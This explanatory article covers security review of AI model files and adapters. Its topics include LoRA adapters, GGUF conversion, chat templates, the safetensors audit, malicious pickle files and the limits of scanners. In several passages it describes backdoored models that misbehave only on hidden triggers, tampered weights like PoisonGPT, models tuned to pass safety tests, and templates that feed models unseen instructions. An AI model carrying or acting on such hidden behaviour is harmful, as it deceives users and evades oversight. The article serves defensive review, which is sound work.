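# Third-party penetration testing and supply-chain review of AI model files and fine-tuning adapters

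## What is a model artifact, and why is testing the application not enough?

Most organisations that use an AI model did not train it. They download it as a set of files from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people and companies publish models. A model artifact is any file needed to run the model, including the weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour), the configuration, the tokenizer, the chat template and any bundled code. The term also covers adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. Outside reviewers examine these files, and how they reached the organisation, to find out how far it can rely on them.

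### What a model repository holds

Qwen3-8B is an open-weight language model, so anyone may download its weights. Qwen, the model team at Alibaba Cloud, keeps it in a 16.4 GB public repository. Nearly all of that is weights, split across five files in the safetensors format, with a small index that records which file holds which part. The total matches the model's size, since 8.2 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 16.4 GB.

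The remaining files are tiny by comparison. A 728-byte configuration file describes the model's architecture to the loading software, and a 239-byte file sets defaults for generating text. The tokenizer files, about 16 MB together, define how the software cuts text into tokens, the numbered fragments that a model processes. There is also a licence and a README, known as the model card, in which the publisher describes the model. Qwen revised a tokenizer file about a month after uploading the weights, so two customers who both "run Qwen3-8B" may have different files. A reviewer therefore needs to know the exact revision as well as the model's name.

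The chat template deserves more attention than it gets. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, so the template has to turn a list of messages into one sequence, with control tokens that mark who is speaking. With the wrong control tokens, a model performs drastically worse. The template is a small program with loops and conditions, written in a language called Jinja. According to Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template*, users can edit the file directly and propose templates for models they do not own. Some repositories keep the template in its own file. Others store it in the tokenizer configuration, which is where Hugging Face's *@huggingface/jinja* fetches the one for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Either way, editing a few lines can affect every conversation without changing the weight files.

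Some repositories also include Python code, usually because the standard software doesn't yet support the model's architecture. Qwen3-8B's repository has none. Even without such code, files in certain older weight formats can run commands when a program opens them.

### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, on a narrower body of examples, so that it suits a particular task. The model that goes into the process is the base model. Full fine-tuning updates every weight and therefore yields a second model as large as the first, which for GPT-3 meant another 350 GB per task. To avoid this, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation. They freeze the base model and learn only a change to it, which they store as the product of two thin matrices:

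W' = W + (α/r)BA

W is one of the base model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is far smaller than d or k, and α is a constant that scales the change. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model. Training then changes only A and B.

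The saving is easy to work out. An adapter stores r(d + k) numbers for each matrix, a count that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets against the dk numbers of the full matrix. Take a matrix of 4096 by 4096 and a rank of 16. B and A hold 65,536 numbers each, 131,072 in all, against 16.8 million in W, or 0.78%. Across a whole model the gap can be wider still, because an adapter need not touch every matrix. When Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 at rank 4, the file shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred such variants and the base model together need about 354 GB, where a hundred full copies would need 35 TB. It is no surprise that people share adapters as separate files. (Hu and colleagues themselves kept the word "adapter" for an earlier method that inserts extra layers; current usage covers LoRA too.)

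A small file can have a large effect. In the worked case, BA is a 4096 by 4096 matrix, so it can change all 16.8 million entries of W. The rank limits the pattern of the change but not its size.

An adapter's author publishes correspondingly little. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, the reference for the most common adapter library, lists three files: the adapter weights, a configuration and an automatically generated README. Two things in the configuration matter to a reviewer. The first is α, which is stored as plain text. Changing it from 16 to 32 doubles the adapter's effect on every matrix without changing the weights. The second is the base model's name and revision. The example configurations leave the revision empty, and the library can load an adapter without either field, so an adapter can circulate with no record of the model it was trained on. The README is also optional.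 For example, the LoRA adapter shown in Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* has only two files, the larger of them 6.3 MB.

### From developer to server

A model changes hands several times between training and use. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a paper from the industry project Coalition for Secure AI, describes separate teams for initial training, fine-tuning and deployment, with the model stored between stages. If the storage permissions are loose, an insider could alter the weights and affect every downstream application. After the developer publishes the model on a hub, strangers build on it.

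Often one of those strangers is a converter. To run a model on modest hardware, people commonly convert it to GGUF, a format that packs the configuration, tokenizer vocabulary and weights into one file, as Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes. The file's metadata also holds the chat template, according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF*. The converter usually also quantizes the weights, storing each number in fewer bits, for example about four instead of sixteen. The format's specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, acknowledges that the weights may then differ from the original and recommends recording any deviation in the metadata. It provides a field for the name of whoever quantized the model, but the field is plain text and anyone can enter any name.

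A converted file depends on the conversion script as well as the source model. InstructLab's *Optional: Converting a Model to GGUF and Quantizing* tells the user to edit the script first so that it writes one block of weights twice under two names. The workaround is innocent, but an outsider could not predict the resulting file's contents from the original repository. Conversion also takes no skill. A hosted service described in Mintlify's *Converting models* accepts the name of any model on Hugging Face and publishes the converted copy under the user's own account. The Hugging Face page for Microsoft's *Qwen3-8B ONNX Models*, a conversion to another format, lists 384 quantized versions of Qwen3-8B. Microsoft warns there that its copy may give slightly different output, and leaves any risk with the user. Qwen publishes its own GGUF files, so a cautious customer can avoid third-party GGUF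 conversions of this model.

An adapter can stay separate until the server loads it, or someone can merge it beforehand by computing and saving W'. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA recovers the base, but this requires having BA, and the subtraction is no longer exact once someone has rounded the merged weights to four bits. A merged model looks like any other model, so a reviewer who receives only the final file cannot tell what the adapter changed.

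Tarnbrook, a fictional company, sells kitchen appliances online. Its customer-support assistant answers questions, looks up orders and drafts refunds. The assistant runs on an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, about the size of Qwen3-8B. One of Tarnbrook's engineers found a rank-16 customer-support adapter on a hub, posted by an account nobody at the company recognizes. The engineer merged the adapter into the base model, sent the result through a hosted converter and copied the output, a single GGUF file of about 5 GB, to Tarnbrook's servers. The assistant works well, and the company now wants an outsider to assess whether it is safe.

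### Four kinds of assessment

Tarnbrook could buy several different services under that description.

| Assessment | What the assessor does | A typical finding at Tarnbrook |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Makes an authorised, time-limited attempt to find and demonstrate exploitable weaknesses in a defined target | A customer can read another customer's order through the chat window |
| Supply-chain review | Examines where a system's components came from, how people made and delivered them, and whether they deserve trust | Nobody recorded which revision of the base model went into the converter |
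| Behavioural red-team exercise | Tries to provoke harmful or unwanted output from the running model | Persistent pleading gets the assistant to promise a refund outside policy |
| Compliance audit | Compares records and practices with a written standard, law or contract | The company has no approval on file for the adapter |

The boundaries depend on the contract. A penetration tester whose scope includes the model files can open them and try to exploit them, and a supply-chain reviewer may run the model as well as trace it. The labels still matter to the buyer, because a pass in one kind of work is little evidence about another. An auditor can confirm that Tarnbrook has a procedure for approving downloads, and that someone followed it, without opening any of the downloaded files. Other companies also hold some of the evidence, so NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning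 Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which cyber-security agencies from several countries released jointly in 2025, advises customers to write audit rights into their contracts with vendors. Tarnbrook has no contract with the stranger who made its adapter, so it can't get audit rights that way.

### What an application tester can and cannot see

Suppose Tarnbrook orders an ordinary penetration test of its support assistant. The tester gets access to the chat window, a few customer accounts and perhaps the website's source code. The tester can then check whether the assistant respects the permissions of the customer it is serving, whether instructions hidden in a retrieved document can hijack it (prompt injection), and whether the web page runs code that appears in the assistant's answers. These faults do real damage, and nobody would find them by studying the model's weights.

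The tester sees the model only indirectly. In the Coalition for Secure AI's description, a customer's question goes through input filters, a search of company documents, and a step that assembles the results before it reaches the model, and the model's answer then goes through output filters. If the assistant declines a dangerous request, a tester who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether it came from the weights or from a filter that Tarnbrook will replace next month.

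Application testing also starts after the server has loaded the model. If the file ran malicious code during loading, the tester is examining a compromised machine on which the assistant still responds as usual. The NCSC New Zealand guidance notes that a model can carry malware and still perform as expected, so good answers are no evidence that the file was safe to load.

Application testing can also miss a backdoor because the tester can try only some of the possible prompts. A backdoor is behaviour that someone planted in a model to appear only under a condition they chose, called the trigger. If the trigger is three particular words in a row from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible phrases. A tester who tries 10,000 of them has covered one in a hundred million, and that assumes the tester knows what form the trigger takes.

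Testers still need to run the model as well as inspect its files. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, part of a non-profit security foundation's widely used list of risks, calls models "binary black boxes" in which static inspection offers little assurance. It recommends extensive red-teaming in the setting where the customer plans to use the model. It also warns that people can fine-tune a model to pass published benchmarks, and describes a hypothetical attacker who releases an insurance model that scores well on safety tests and misbehaves only on narrow triggers. Tarnbrook needs both the application tested and the files examined, and it needs to know what each piece of work was meant to find out.

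### The four questions

A reviewer of model artifacts may try to answer any of four questions: is the file safe to load, is it the file its publisher released, was it made as claimed, and does it contain hidden behaviour? A file can pass on one of these and fail on another, so combining them into "is the model safe?", as people tend to do, causes problems.

A safetensors file can load without running any code, which protects the machine, and still contain weights that someone has tampered with. OWASP cites PoisonGPT, a demonstration that directly changed a model's parameters to make it spread misinformation and got the model past Hugging Face's safety features. A check for executable code would not detect this tampering, because the harm was in what the model told its users. The reverse also happens. A model may answer every question well and come in a file that installs malware when opened.

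To check that a file is the one its publisher released, the reviewer computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and compares it with the publisher's, or verifies a digital signature. According to the NCSC New Zealand guidance, this confirms integrity against the source but misses anything that happened before publication. An attacker who takes over a developer's hub account can upload a poisoned model, and every customer's copy will match it. OWASP also describes an attacker who publishes a fake under the name of WizardLM, a model withdrawn from circulation. Customers who check their download against the fake's page will find a match.

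A true account of how a model was made does not rule out hidden behaviour. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that attackers can plant material on web pages that a developer will later collect. The developer could then truthfully say that it trained on text from the public web, without knowing that its model has a backdoor. A model without hidden behaviour can also come with a false account of its origin, for example if a company breaches the licence of a rival's model by publishing it as original work. OWASP observes that users rely on model cards, although the cards do not guarantee where a model came from.

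Tarnbrook cannot yet answer any of the four questions. The one about the publisher's file is difficult because merging and quantizing changed the weights, so the 5 GB file on Tarnbrook's servers will not match a hash from the base model's developer or the adapter's author, even if everyone involved was honest. Only a conversion service released that file, and it never claimed to have checked what it was given.

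## What does a third-party review cover, and how is it carried out?

Most reports from third-party reviews are confidential because the client decides who may read the report it paid for, and few companies want to publish a list of their own weaknesses. Outsiders therefore learn about the typical review mainly from guidance, security firms' descriptions of their services, and a few reports that clients chose to release. These sources are fairly consistent about what can go wrong with a model artifact, but they contain much less on how a reviewer should spend the available days.

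### What the published guidance covers

The broadest official text is the national cyber agencies' joint guidance, which the previous section cited in its New Zealand edition. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber-security and signals-intelligence agency, first published it on 16 October 2025 and updated it on 5 March 2026. The US National Security Agency and agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-signed it. The guidance divides the supply chain into six components: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services.

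The agencies wrote for organisations that deploy or develop AI systems, including those that develop them in-house. For each kind of risk, they give a key question that developers can ask about their own work and customers can put to a vendor. The four questions about models are how the organisation verifies that nobody has compromised a saved model, how it knows that nobody has maliciously modified the model, how it knows that nobody has hidden malware in it, and how it makes the model resilient to unusual inputs. Customers can put these questions to a vendor only if there is one who will answer. Tarnbrook's adapter came from a stranger, so a reviewer has to turn the questions into checks on the files themselves.

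The agencies recommend weight formats that cannot contain executable code, and note that these rarely have significant downsides. Their other countermeasures include pruning, compressing or further fine-tuning a model, which can break up malware hidden in its weights but often reduces its performance. All of these alter the file, so anyone who later wants to know what the original contained must have kept an untouched copy.

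The Coalition for Secure AI sorts threats under data, models, applications and infrastructure, with separate lists for organisations that make models and those that use them. It gives a likely impact and a mitigation for each threat. Two entries fit Tarnbrook closely. The first covers files that can run code on loading, and the Coalition recommends using only safe formats and checking a signature before loading. The second covers missing or false provenance, and the Coalition recommends a strict policy of not deploying any model that lacks proper records, which would have kept Tarnbrook's assistant from going live.

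The Coalition also lists the threat of someone using fraudulent evaluation results to get a malicious model approved. It recommends keeping a tamper-proof record of the evaluation method and results. A reviewer without such a record should rerun the important tests instead of copying the scores from a model card. The Coalition does not exempt models that a company trained itself from review, because an insider's changes to stored weights may leave few traces.

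OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* is closer to a tester's checklist. It has 32 numbered tests, of which 14 concern the application, seven the model, six the infrastructure and five the data. Four bear directly on model artifacts:

- AITG-INF-01, supply-chain tampering
- AITG-INF-05, fine-tuning poisoning, where "poisoning" means deliberately corrupting a model or its training data
- AITG-MOD-02, runtime model poisoning
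- AITG-MOD-03, poisoned training sets

OWASP's test numbers are useful in a contract because two bidders who both offer AITG-INF-01 are at least offering work under the same heading. But no OWASP test has adapters, file formats or signatures in its title, so a buyer who wants an adapter examined should ask for that explicitly.

### The stages of an engagement

Neither the agencies nor the Coalition prescribes an order of work, so the sequence below is inferred from their advice, the public report discussed later in this section, and the dependencies between steps. In the last column, "guidance" marks steps that at least one published document recommends, and "practice" marks steps inferred from how reviewers work.

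| Stage | What the reviewer needs | Evidence that results | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and written authorisation | A client with authority over the targets; agreed dates and limits | A signed scope with coverage criteria | Guidance for the criteria, practice for the authorisation |
| Inventory | Server access, download records, the engineers who built the system | A list of artifacts with sources and revisions | Guidance |
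| Threat model | The inventory and an account of how files reach the server | A ranked list of attacks to look for | Guidance |
| Recording file hashes | Untouched copies of the files | A list that fixes exactly what the review examined | Guidance for hashing, practice for doing it at the outset |
| Static inspection | The files, format specifications, scanners | Parsed contents, with any code or anomalies | Guidance |
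| Loading in isolation | A disposable machine without credentials | A log of processes, file access and network connections | Guidance for datasets and third-party code, practice for weight files |
| Dependency review | The exact software versions on the server | Packages matched to known vulnerabilities | Guidance |
| Adapter and behaviour tests | The base model, the separate adapter, test prompts | Outputs with and without the adapter | Guidance for testing the model, practice for the comparison |
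| Provenance checks | Supplier records, signatures, repository history | Each claim about origin, with its support | Guidance |
| Report | Notes and logs from every stage | Findings, and a list of what went untested | Guidance for the untested areas, practice for the rest |
| Retest | The corrected files or code | The status of each finding | Guidance for new model versions, practice for fixes |

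Authorisation comes first because several later steps would count as an attack without it. Tarnbrook can authorise tests on its own servers and its copies of the files, but not on the hub or the conversion service, which belong to other companies. For those, reviewers have to rely on what the companies publish or are willing to tell them.

The scope should also specify how deep the review goes. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends setting minimum criteria in advance for which layers the testers will cover, to what depth and with how many test inputs. That advice concerns AI agents, but it applies equally to file reviews, because "examine the model" could mean an hour with a scanner or a month of experiments.

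For the inventory, the agencies want each customer to keep a registry of the model versions it has verified, tested and approved. Tarnbrook has no registry, so the reviewer reconstructs the history from download logs and the engineer's memory. If the account's owner has deleted the separate adapter file and nobody kept a copy, the reviewer can test only the merged model.

The threat model then starts with the people who could have changed something. At Tarnbrook these are the adapter's author, whoever controls the conversion service, and any employee who can write to the model server. The adapter's author would most likely have altered the model's behaviour. The conversion service handled the whole file, so whoever controls it could also have changed the chat template. The reviewer can use this ranking to decide where to spend most of the time.

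Before opening anything, the reviewer records a hash of every file. OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for the security of open-source software, has a model-signing format that lists every file in a bundle with its hash and covers the whole list with one signature. The reviewer needs only the list for this step. The hashes start a chain of custody, a record of who held the evidence and when. OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* includes chain of custody among the defences against poisoned models. Without the hashes, Tarnbrook could swap in a different model a week later and keep showing customers the same favourable report.

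Static inspection means reading the files without running them. The reviewer parses the GGUF file's metadata, checks the sizes declared there against the file's actual length, and compares the chat template line by line with the one the base model's developer published. Scanners help, and the agencies recommend them, but they warn that a scanner's effectiveness can be hard to verify and that users should assess it themselves. A report that mentions a clean scan should at least name the scanner and its version.

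The reviewer next loads the model on a machine that holds nothing of value and watches what happens. The agencies recommend dedicated isolated systems for datasets from outside. Applying this advice to weight files is an inference, but a small one, since the agencies also tell readers to treat all content from the web as untrusted. To recognise unusual behaviour, the reviewer needs a record of normal behaviour. The Coalition suggests recording which functions of the AI framework a model calls during training, fine-tuning and validation, so that an unexpected call to the network or the file system stands out later. An outside reviewer has no such record from the developer, but can load the developer's own release of the base model in the same software and compare the two logs. If the log contains no unexpected calls, the reviewer knows only that none occurred on that machine during that run.

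The dependency review covers the programs around the model, such as the server software that reads the GGUF file. The reviewer lists the installed packages and looks up each version in databases of known vulnerabilities. This goes faster if the client keeps a software bill of materials (a list of the packages in a system), but the reviewer should still compare that list with what is on the server.

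Adapter and behaviour tests need a point of comparison. If the adapter is a separate file, the reviewer can send the same prompts to the base model with and without it, keep every setting the same, and attribute the differences to the adapter. If the reviewer has only Tarnbrook's merged and quantized file, some of the differences come from rounding. Comparing that file with a copy of the base model quantized with the same settings removes much of that uncertainty. More generally, the agencies warn that a comparison is worthless if someone has tampered with the reference data.

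In a provenance check, the reviewer looks for evidence, beyond someone's word, that supports the history in the inventory. The Coalition tells customers of hosted models to request evidence such as signed proof that the infrastructure matches its declared configuration, reports of dependency scans, access logs, a traceable history of the model files and assessments by independent auditors. It also tells them to request penetration-test reports for the platforms that run the models. A commercial supplier can provide at least some of this. Tarnbrook's adapter may have only a repository history, a configuration file and a README. The reviewer can still record which claims these support and which ones nobody can check.

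The report should answer each of the four questions separately, since Tarnbrook might get a clean result on loading and no result on origin. It should also list what the reviewer did not test, because "coverage gaps are findings", according to the OWASP AI Exchange.

The last stage, the retest, can mean repeating most of the technical work for a model file, whereas a software reviewer can often look at a few changed lines. Suppose the reviewer advises Tarnbrook to rebuild its model from the developer's release and convert it in-house. This produces a new file with a new hash, but the earlier inspection, isolated loading and behaviour tests all applied to the old one. The agencies ask customers to verify and test every new version before approving it.

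### A public example: the safetensors review

In March 2023 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, hired the New York security firm Trail of Bits to review safetensors, a library that Hugging Face maintains for reading and writing model weights in the format of the same name. EleutherAI asked for the report to be public, so outsiders can follow the whole engagement. Two consultants worked from 20 to 24 March, for a total of two person-weeks (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023, *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*). The firm delivered a draft on 27 March, reviewed the fixes on 26 April and issued the final report on 3 May.

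The consultants listed four questions they set out to answer, and said the list was not exhaustive. Could an attacker use flaws in the library to run code on another machine or crash it? Did the library check its input well enough when loading a file? Did its tests include invalid and hostile files? Was the format specified precisely enough that two programs would read the same file the same way?

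The consultants had the source code and documentation, and they reviewed one exact revision of the code. They read it by hand, paying attention to input checks and memory safety, and used automated tools to search for risky coding patterns, dependencies with known vulnerabilities and code that the existing tests never reached. They also wrote property tests, which generate random inputs and check that a rule always holds. One of these built 100 random sets of tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up a model), saved them, loaded them again and checked that nothing had changed. To make the test pass, the consultants had to make assumptions about things the specification left open, such as that no tensor has a dimension of zero, and this partly answered their fourth question.

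They reported ten findings, with these severities:

| Severity | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | |
| Medium | 3 | Extra or missing data after the header; arithmetic overflow; too few tests with hostile input |
| Low | 3 | Unchecked limits when reading part of a tensor; ambiguous JSON; Python packages without version limits |
| Informational | 3 | Empty tensors; a possible crash when saving; infinite or undefined numbers |
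| Undetermined | 1 | Code execution in the conversion utility |

The safetensors format exists to prevent an attacker's code from running when someone merely opens a file, and none of the ten findings describes a way around that protection. None was rated high-severity either, but the consultants rated the code's arithmetic, data handling and documentation as weak. They rated its memory safety as strong. Tests ran more than 87% of the lines in the main library, but very few tests covered the paths the code takes when a file is invalid, which are the paths that matter if the file comes from an attacker.

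The first finding was that the library accepted files with extra data at the end. A safetensors file starts with the size of its header, followed by the header itself and then the tensors' numbers. The header is written in JSON, a text format, and gives each tensor's name, type and shape and the positions where its data starts and ends. The library checked that there were no gaps between tensors, but it didn't check that the last tensor ended where the file did. If the header accounted for 1,000 bytes of data and the file held 1,500, the library accepted the file and ignored the other 500.

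Those spare bytes could hold a second file. Some formats, including ZIP, tolerate unrelated data at the front, so a single file can be valid in two formats at once. Security researchers call such a file a polyglot. One program might open it as a safetensors model and another as a model for Keras, a different AI library, and the two would load different weights. The consultants demonstrated this with their own report, a PDF that is also a valid ZIP archive containing four example polyglots.

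Dahlgren and colleagues rated the finding medium in severity and low in difficulty, which on their scale means that public tools for exploiting the flaw exist or that someone could script them. A polyglot made by the publisher would pass a hash check, and a reviewer who opens it in one program could approve weights that the customer's server never loads.

Ambiguities in JSON create a similar problem. The JSON standard does not specify what a program should do if a header lists the same name twice. Hugging Face's library rejected such a file, Python's built-in parser kept the last entry, and a popular Go parser kept the first. The same file could therefore yield different tensors in different programs. The consultants recommended a strict specification in the short term and dropping JSON from the format in the long term.

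The finding on the conversion utility is the closest to Tarnbrook's situation. The library's script for converting weight files from PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, to safetensors first loaded the PyTorch file in a way that let the file run code. The documentation described the resulting file as safe, meaning nobody could put code into it, but did not mention the risk to the machine doing the conversion. A malicious input could take over that machine and leave a harmless-looking output. The consultants did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own hub, or what would protect the hub if it did, so they left the severity undetermined. Tarnbrook also can't say what its conversion service does with the files it receives.

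By the time of the fix review, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings. The library now rejected any file with extra data at the end, checked for arithmetic overflow, and had more tests with invalid input. The unresolved finding concerned empty tensors. Hugging Face had added a fix but withdrew it because PyTorch and other libraries produce models with empty tensors, which the stricter version could not read.

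However, "resolved" covers quite different outcomes. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message to the conversion utility, whereas the consultants' long-term advice had been to restrict the loading step if possible or else remove the script. It improved the documentation for the ambiguous JSON and documented the existing behaviour for infinite and undefined numbers. These may be reasonable choices for a widely used library, but a client who reads only the word "resolved" would not know that some of the risk remains. The fixes also apply to Hugging Face's own library, so a program with its own safetensors parser does not get them automatically.

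Trail of Bits examined a format and the code that reads it, but did not review any model's weights. Its report therefore provides no evidence about who trained a given model, whether a given download was authentic or what a model would do when prompted. Two consultants found ten issues in one small library in a week, and the firm cautions that time-limited work does not produce a comprehensive list of flaws. Of the stages above, the report documents scope, static inspection, dependency review, reporting and retest in detail, but it does not cover the stages that deal with an actual model.

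### Other published reviews

Trail of Bits' *AI/ML Security and Safety*, which describes the firm's services, lists only two public AI assessments: the safetensors review and an October 2023 review of YOLOv7, a system that detects objects in images. The YOLOv7 review took four person-weeks, twice as much as the safetensors review. The library entry for the safetensors review, Trail of Bits' *SafeTensors* (2023), appears beside two audits from September 2026. One, listed under OpenAI's name, is of OpenClaw, an AI agent program. The other deals with secure server-side memory in Private AI Compute, Google's cloud service for running AI on personal data. Judging by their titles, both 2026 audits appear to cover software and infrastructure around models rather than downloaded weights or adapters.

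The services on offer cover much more than the published work. Trail of Bits says it assesses training data, model artifacts, hardware and deployed agents. It promises severity and difficulty ratings and an exploit scenario for every finding, along with runnable demonstrations and a retest after the client makes fixes. Several of these promises match the safetensors report, which makes them somewhat more credible. But they come from the firm's own advertisement, as does its comparison with what other firms deliver. An outsider cannot tell from the advertisement how often clients buy a review of model files, how long one takes or what it tends to find.

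Tarnbrook therefore has no published norm to hold a bidder to. It can ask which of the stages the price includes, which files the reviewer will hash and open, and whether the reviewer will test the adapter separately. In the safetensors review, two consultants with access to the source code needed a week for one library, which gives a rough sense of scale. A bidder who offers to cover Tarnbrook's model, adapter, conversion and server in the same time will have to leave a good deal out, and should say in advance what it will omit.

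## Can a model file run code when it is loaded, and do scanners catch it?

Some model files can take over a computer as soon as a program opens them, before anyone types a prompt. Others cannot, because their format has no way to call a function. In published tests, the best scanners and restricted loaders stopped every malicious file, but several of them also rejected a large share of the harmless ones. Those tests mainly cover attacks that happen on loading. In November 2026, a researcher found five malicious models on Hugging Face that worked through the chat template and did nothing when loaded.

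### Why opening a pickle file can run code

Pickle is the built-in format for saving objects in Python, the language of most AI software. PyTorch and many other libraries have long used it to save model weights. A pickle file holds a series of instructions that Python runs one by one to rebuild the saved object. Some instructions create simple things, such as a number or a list. Others name a function in an installed library, fetch it and call it with arguments from the file.

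The pickle format allows function calls because some objects are awkward to store directly. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose numbers sit in a separate file. The pickle names a function that can read that file, and Python calls the function when it loads the pickle. But the format does not restrict which function a pickle may name. An attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands, and Python will call it with all the permissions of the person who opened the file. The model may still work normally afterwards. Security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011, and malicious pickles on Hugging Face have stolen credentials and given attackers remote control of the machines that loaded them.

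How common pickle files are depends on which models one counts. Kellas and colleagues found them in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found them in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, all created between July 2025 and June 2026. New models probably use pickle less, but the older models are still online, and their downloads were rising in the earlier study.

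Large language models now mostly come as safetensors or GGUF files, but some are still distributed with pickle files alongside. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that included a pickle file of training settings. Adapters can also be pickles, because the common adapter library reads both safetensors and the older, pickle-based PyTorch format. If Tarnbrook's adapter was a malicious pickle, its code could have run on the engineer's computer during the merge, and the GGUF file on the company's server would show no trace of it. The reviewer should therefore ask for the original download and the machine that opened it.

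### Data-only formats and the code beside them

A safetensors file contains only a header describing the tensors, followed by raw numbers that the loading program copies into memory. The file cannot specify a function for the program to call, and Trail of Bits found no way around this protection. GGUF also stores data without instructions for rebuilding Python objects. An attacker would need to exploit a flaw in the loading program to run code when either type of file is loaded.

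A model's weights are useless without code that arranges them into layers. For common architectures, the library includes that code. If a repository supplies its own Python files for a new architecture, Hugging Face's Transformers library runs them only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. The files then run with the user's permissions, however safe the weight format is. The user cannot use the option to allow the layer definitions but block a network connection. A reviewer has to read the files as ordinary software and tell the client to pin the exact revision, because the publisher can change the files after the review.

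Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *When Secure Isn't*, describe this as shifting the trust problem, because a file containing only weights is safer to open but the user still has to get the architecture code from someone. PyTorch Hub, a service for loading models straight from GitHub, downloads a repository and runs its loading code without scanning it or checking its integrity.

Some attackers ask the user to run a program. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) describes a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter release and copied its model card almost word for word. It also contained a Python file that fetched data-stealing malware on Windows. The repository reached Hugging Face's list of top trending repositories and showed more than 200,000 downloads before the site removed it. Users had to start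 the program themselves, so even a perfect check of the weight files would not have protected them.

A saved Keras model may contain compiled Python code, because Keras's Lambda layers let a developer use any Python expression as a layer. The `safe_mode` option, on by default, sets Keras to reject such layers.

The chat template poses a different risk because it supplies part of every prompt, so whoever controls it can give the model instructions that the user never sees. It cannot start a program on the user's machine unless the software that interprets it has a flaw. People who download a GGUF file for its weights also get the template, and they rarely have a reason to open it.

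### Formats and labels that promise safety

Digregorio and colleagues tested whether Keras's `safe_mode` and Skops are as secure as their reputation suggests. Skops is a format for models made with the scikit-learn library, and Hugging Face introduced it as a safer alternative to pickle. The researchers found six previously unknown flaws, three in each, all of which let a malicious model run code when loaded. The developers have since fixed all six.

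Both formats describe a model in JSON, which cannot run. But the loading software fetched and called Python code based on that text, and its checks had gaps, so the file format was a poor guide to the risk. Google's security team, which handled some of the Keras reports, told the researchers that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

The researchers then tested Hugging Face's safety labels. With the company's permission, they uploaded seven malicious files and four harmless ones, several weeks after the flaws had become public. Four scanners examine each upload, and the site shows the most severe verdict. It labelled four of the malicious files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and never finished scanning the seventh. It also labelled two of the harmless files "Unsafe" because they contained a Lambda layer, although the layer did nothing.

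The two malicious files marked "Safe" were both in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. One scanner reported "No issue" and another "not a model", and the site displayed these results as "Safe" even though no scanner had really examined the files. Eleven files are too few to estimate an error rate, but these results show that a reviewer should check whether a scanner can read the file's format.

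Labels also influence how careful people are. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and showed them two versions of the same Keras code. With `safe_mode` off, 83% worried that the model might run arbitrary code, but with it on, only 15% did. The sample was small, and the researchers call the results indicative. They also found that Keras accepted the `safe_mode` setting for an older file format but silently ignored it.

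### Four ways to stop a malicious pickle

The oldest defence is a list of forbidden functions. ModelScan, a free scanner from Protect AI, reads a pickle without running it and looks for functions on its list. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines such a list with a list of known safe functions. Lists of forbidden functions work well against known attacks. In a test by Kellas and colleagues, ModelScan missed 9 of 84 malicious files, and five of those it missed used functions that were not on its list. Every library a user installs adds more functions, so nobody can complete the list.

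Function lists also cause false alarms, since many functions have both harmless and harmful uses. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious, though all three scanners in their study flagged all 21. Most of the files were image-recognition models that used a general-purpose Python function to look up part of the model.

PyTorch's weights-only loader, the default since version 2.6, blocks any function that isn't on a short list of allowed ones. In the same test, it blocked all 84 malicious files but also 95 of 252 harmless ones. Kellas and colleagues also examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles, and 15.4% contained at least one model that the loader would block. A user who needs such a model will be tempted to turn the protection off. Flair, a text-analysis library, turns it off for its users so that its own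 models will load, and one of those models has more than a million downloads.

PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, derives a separate policy for each kind of model from the library that made it. They reason that a harmless pickle needs only the functions that rebuild the model, and that the library's source code shows which ones those are. The tool starts from the class of model the user expects to load. If the class defines its own method for rebuilding, PickleBall permits the function that the method calls and then examines the types of its arguments. Otherwise, it permits the class itself and then examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes. It repeats this process until it finds no new classes.

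This produces a list of what a file may import and a much shorter list of what it may call. For Ultralytics' YOLOv11, a popular image-recognition library, the lists have 1,816 and 61 entries. During loading, a replacement for Python's pickle module enforces both. If a file refers to something not on the longer list, PickleBall inserts an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program later tries to use it. A model can therefore load even if it contains unneeded training records.

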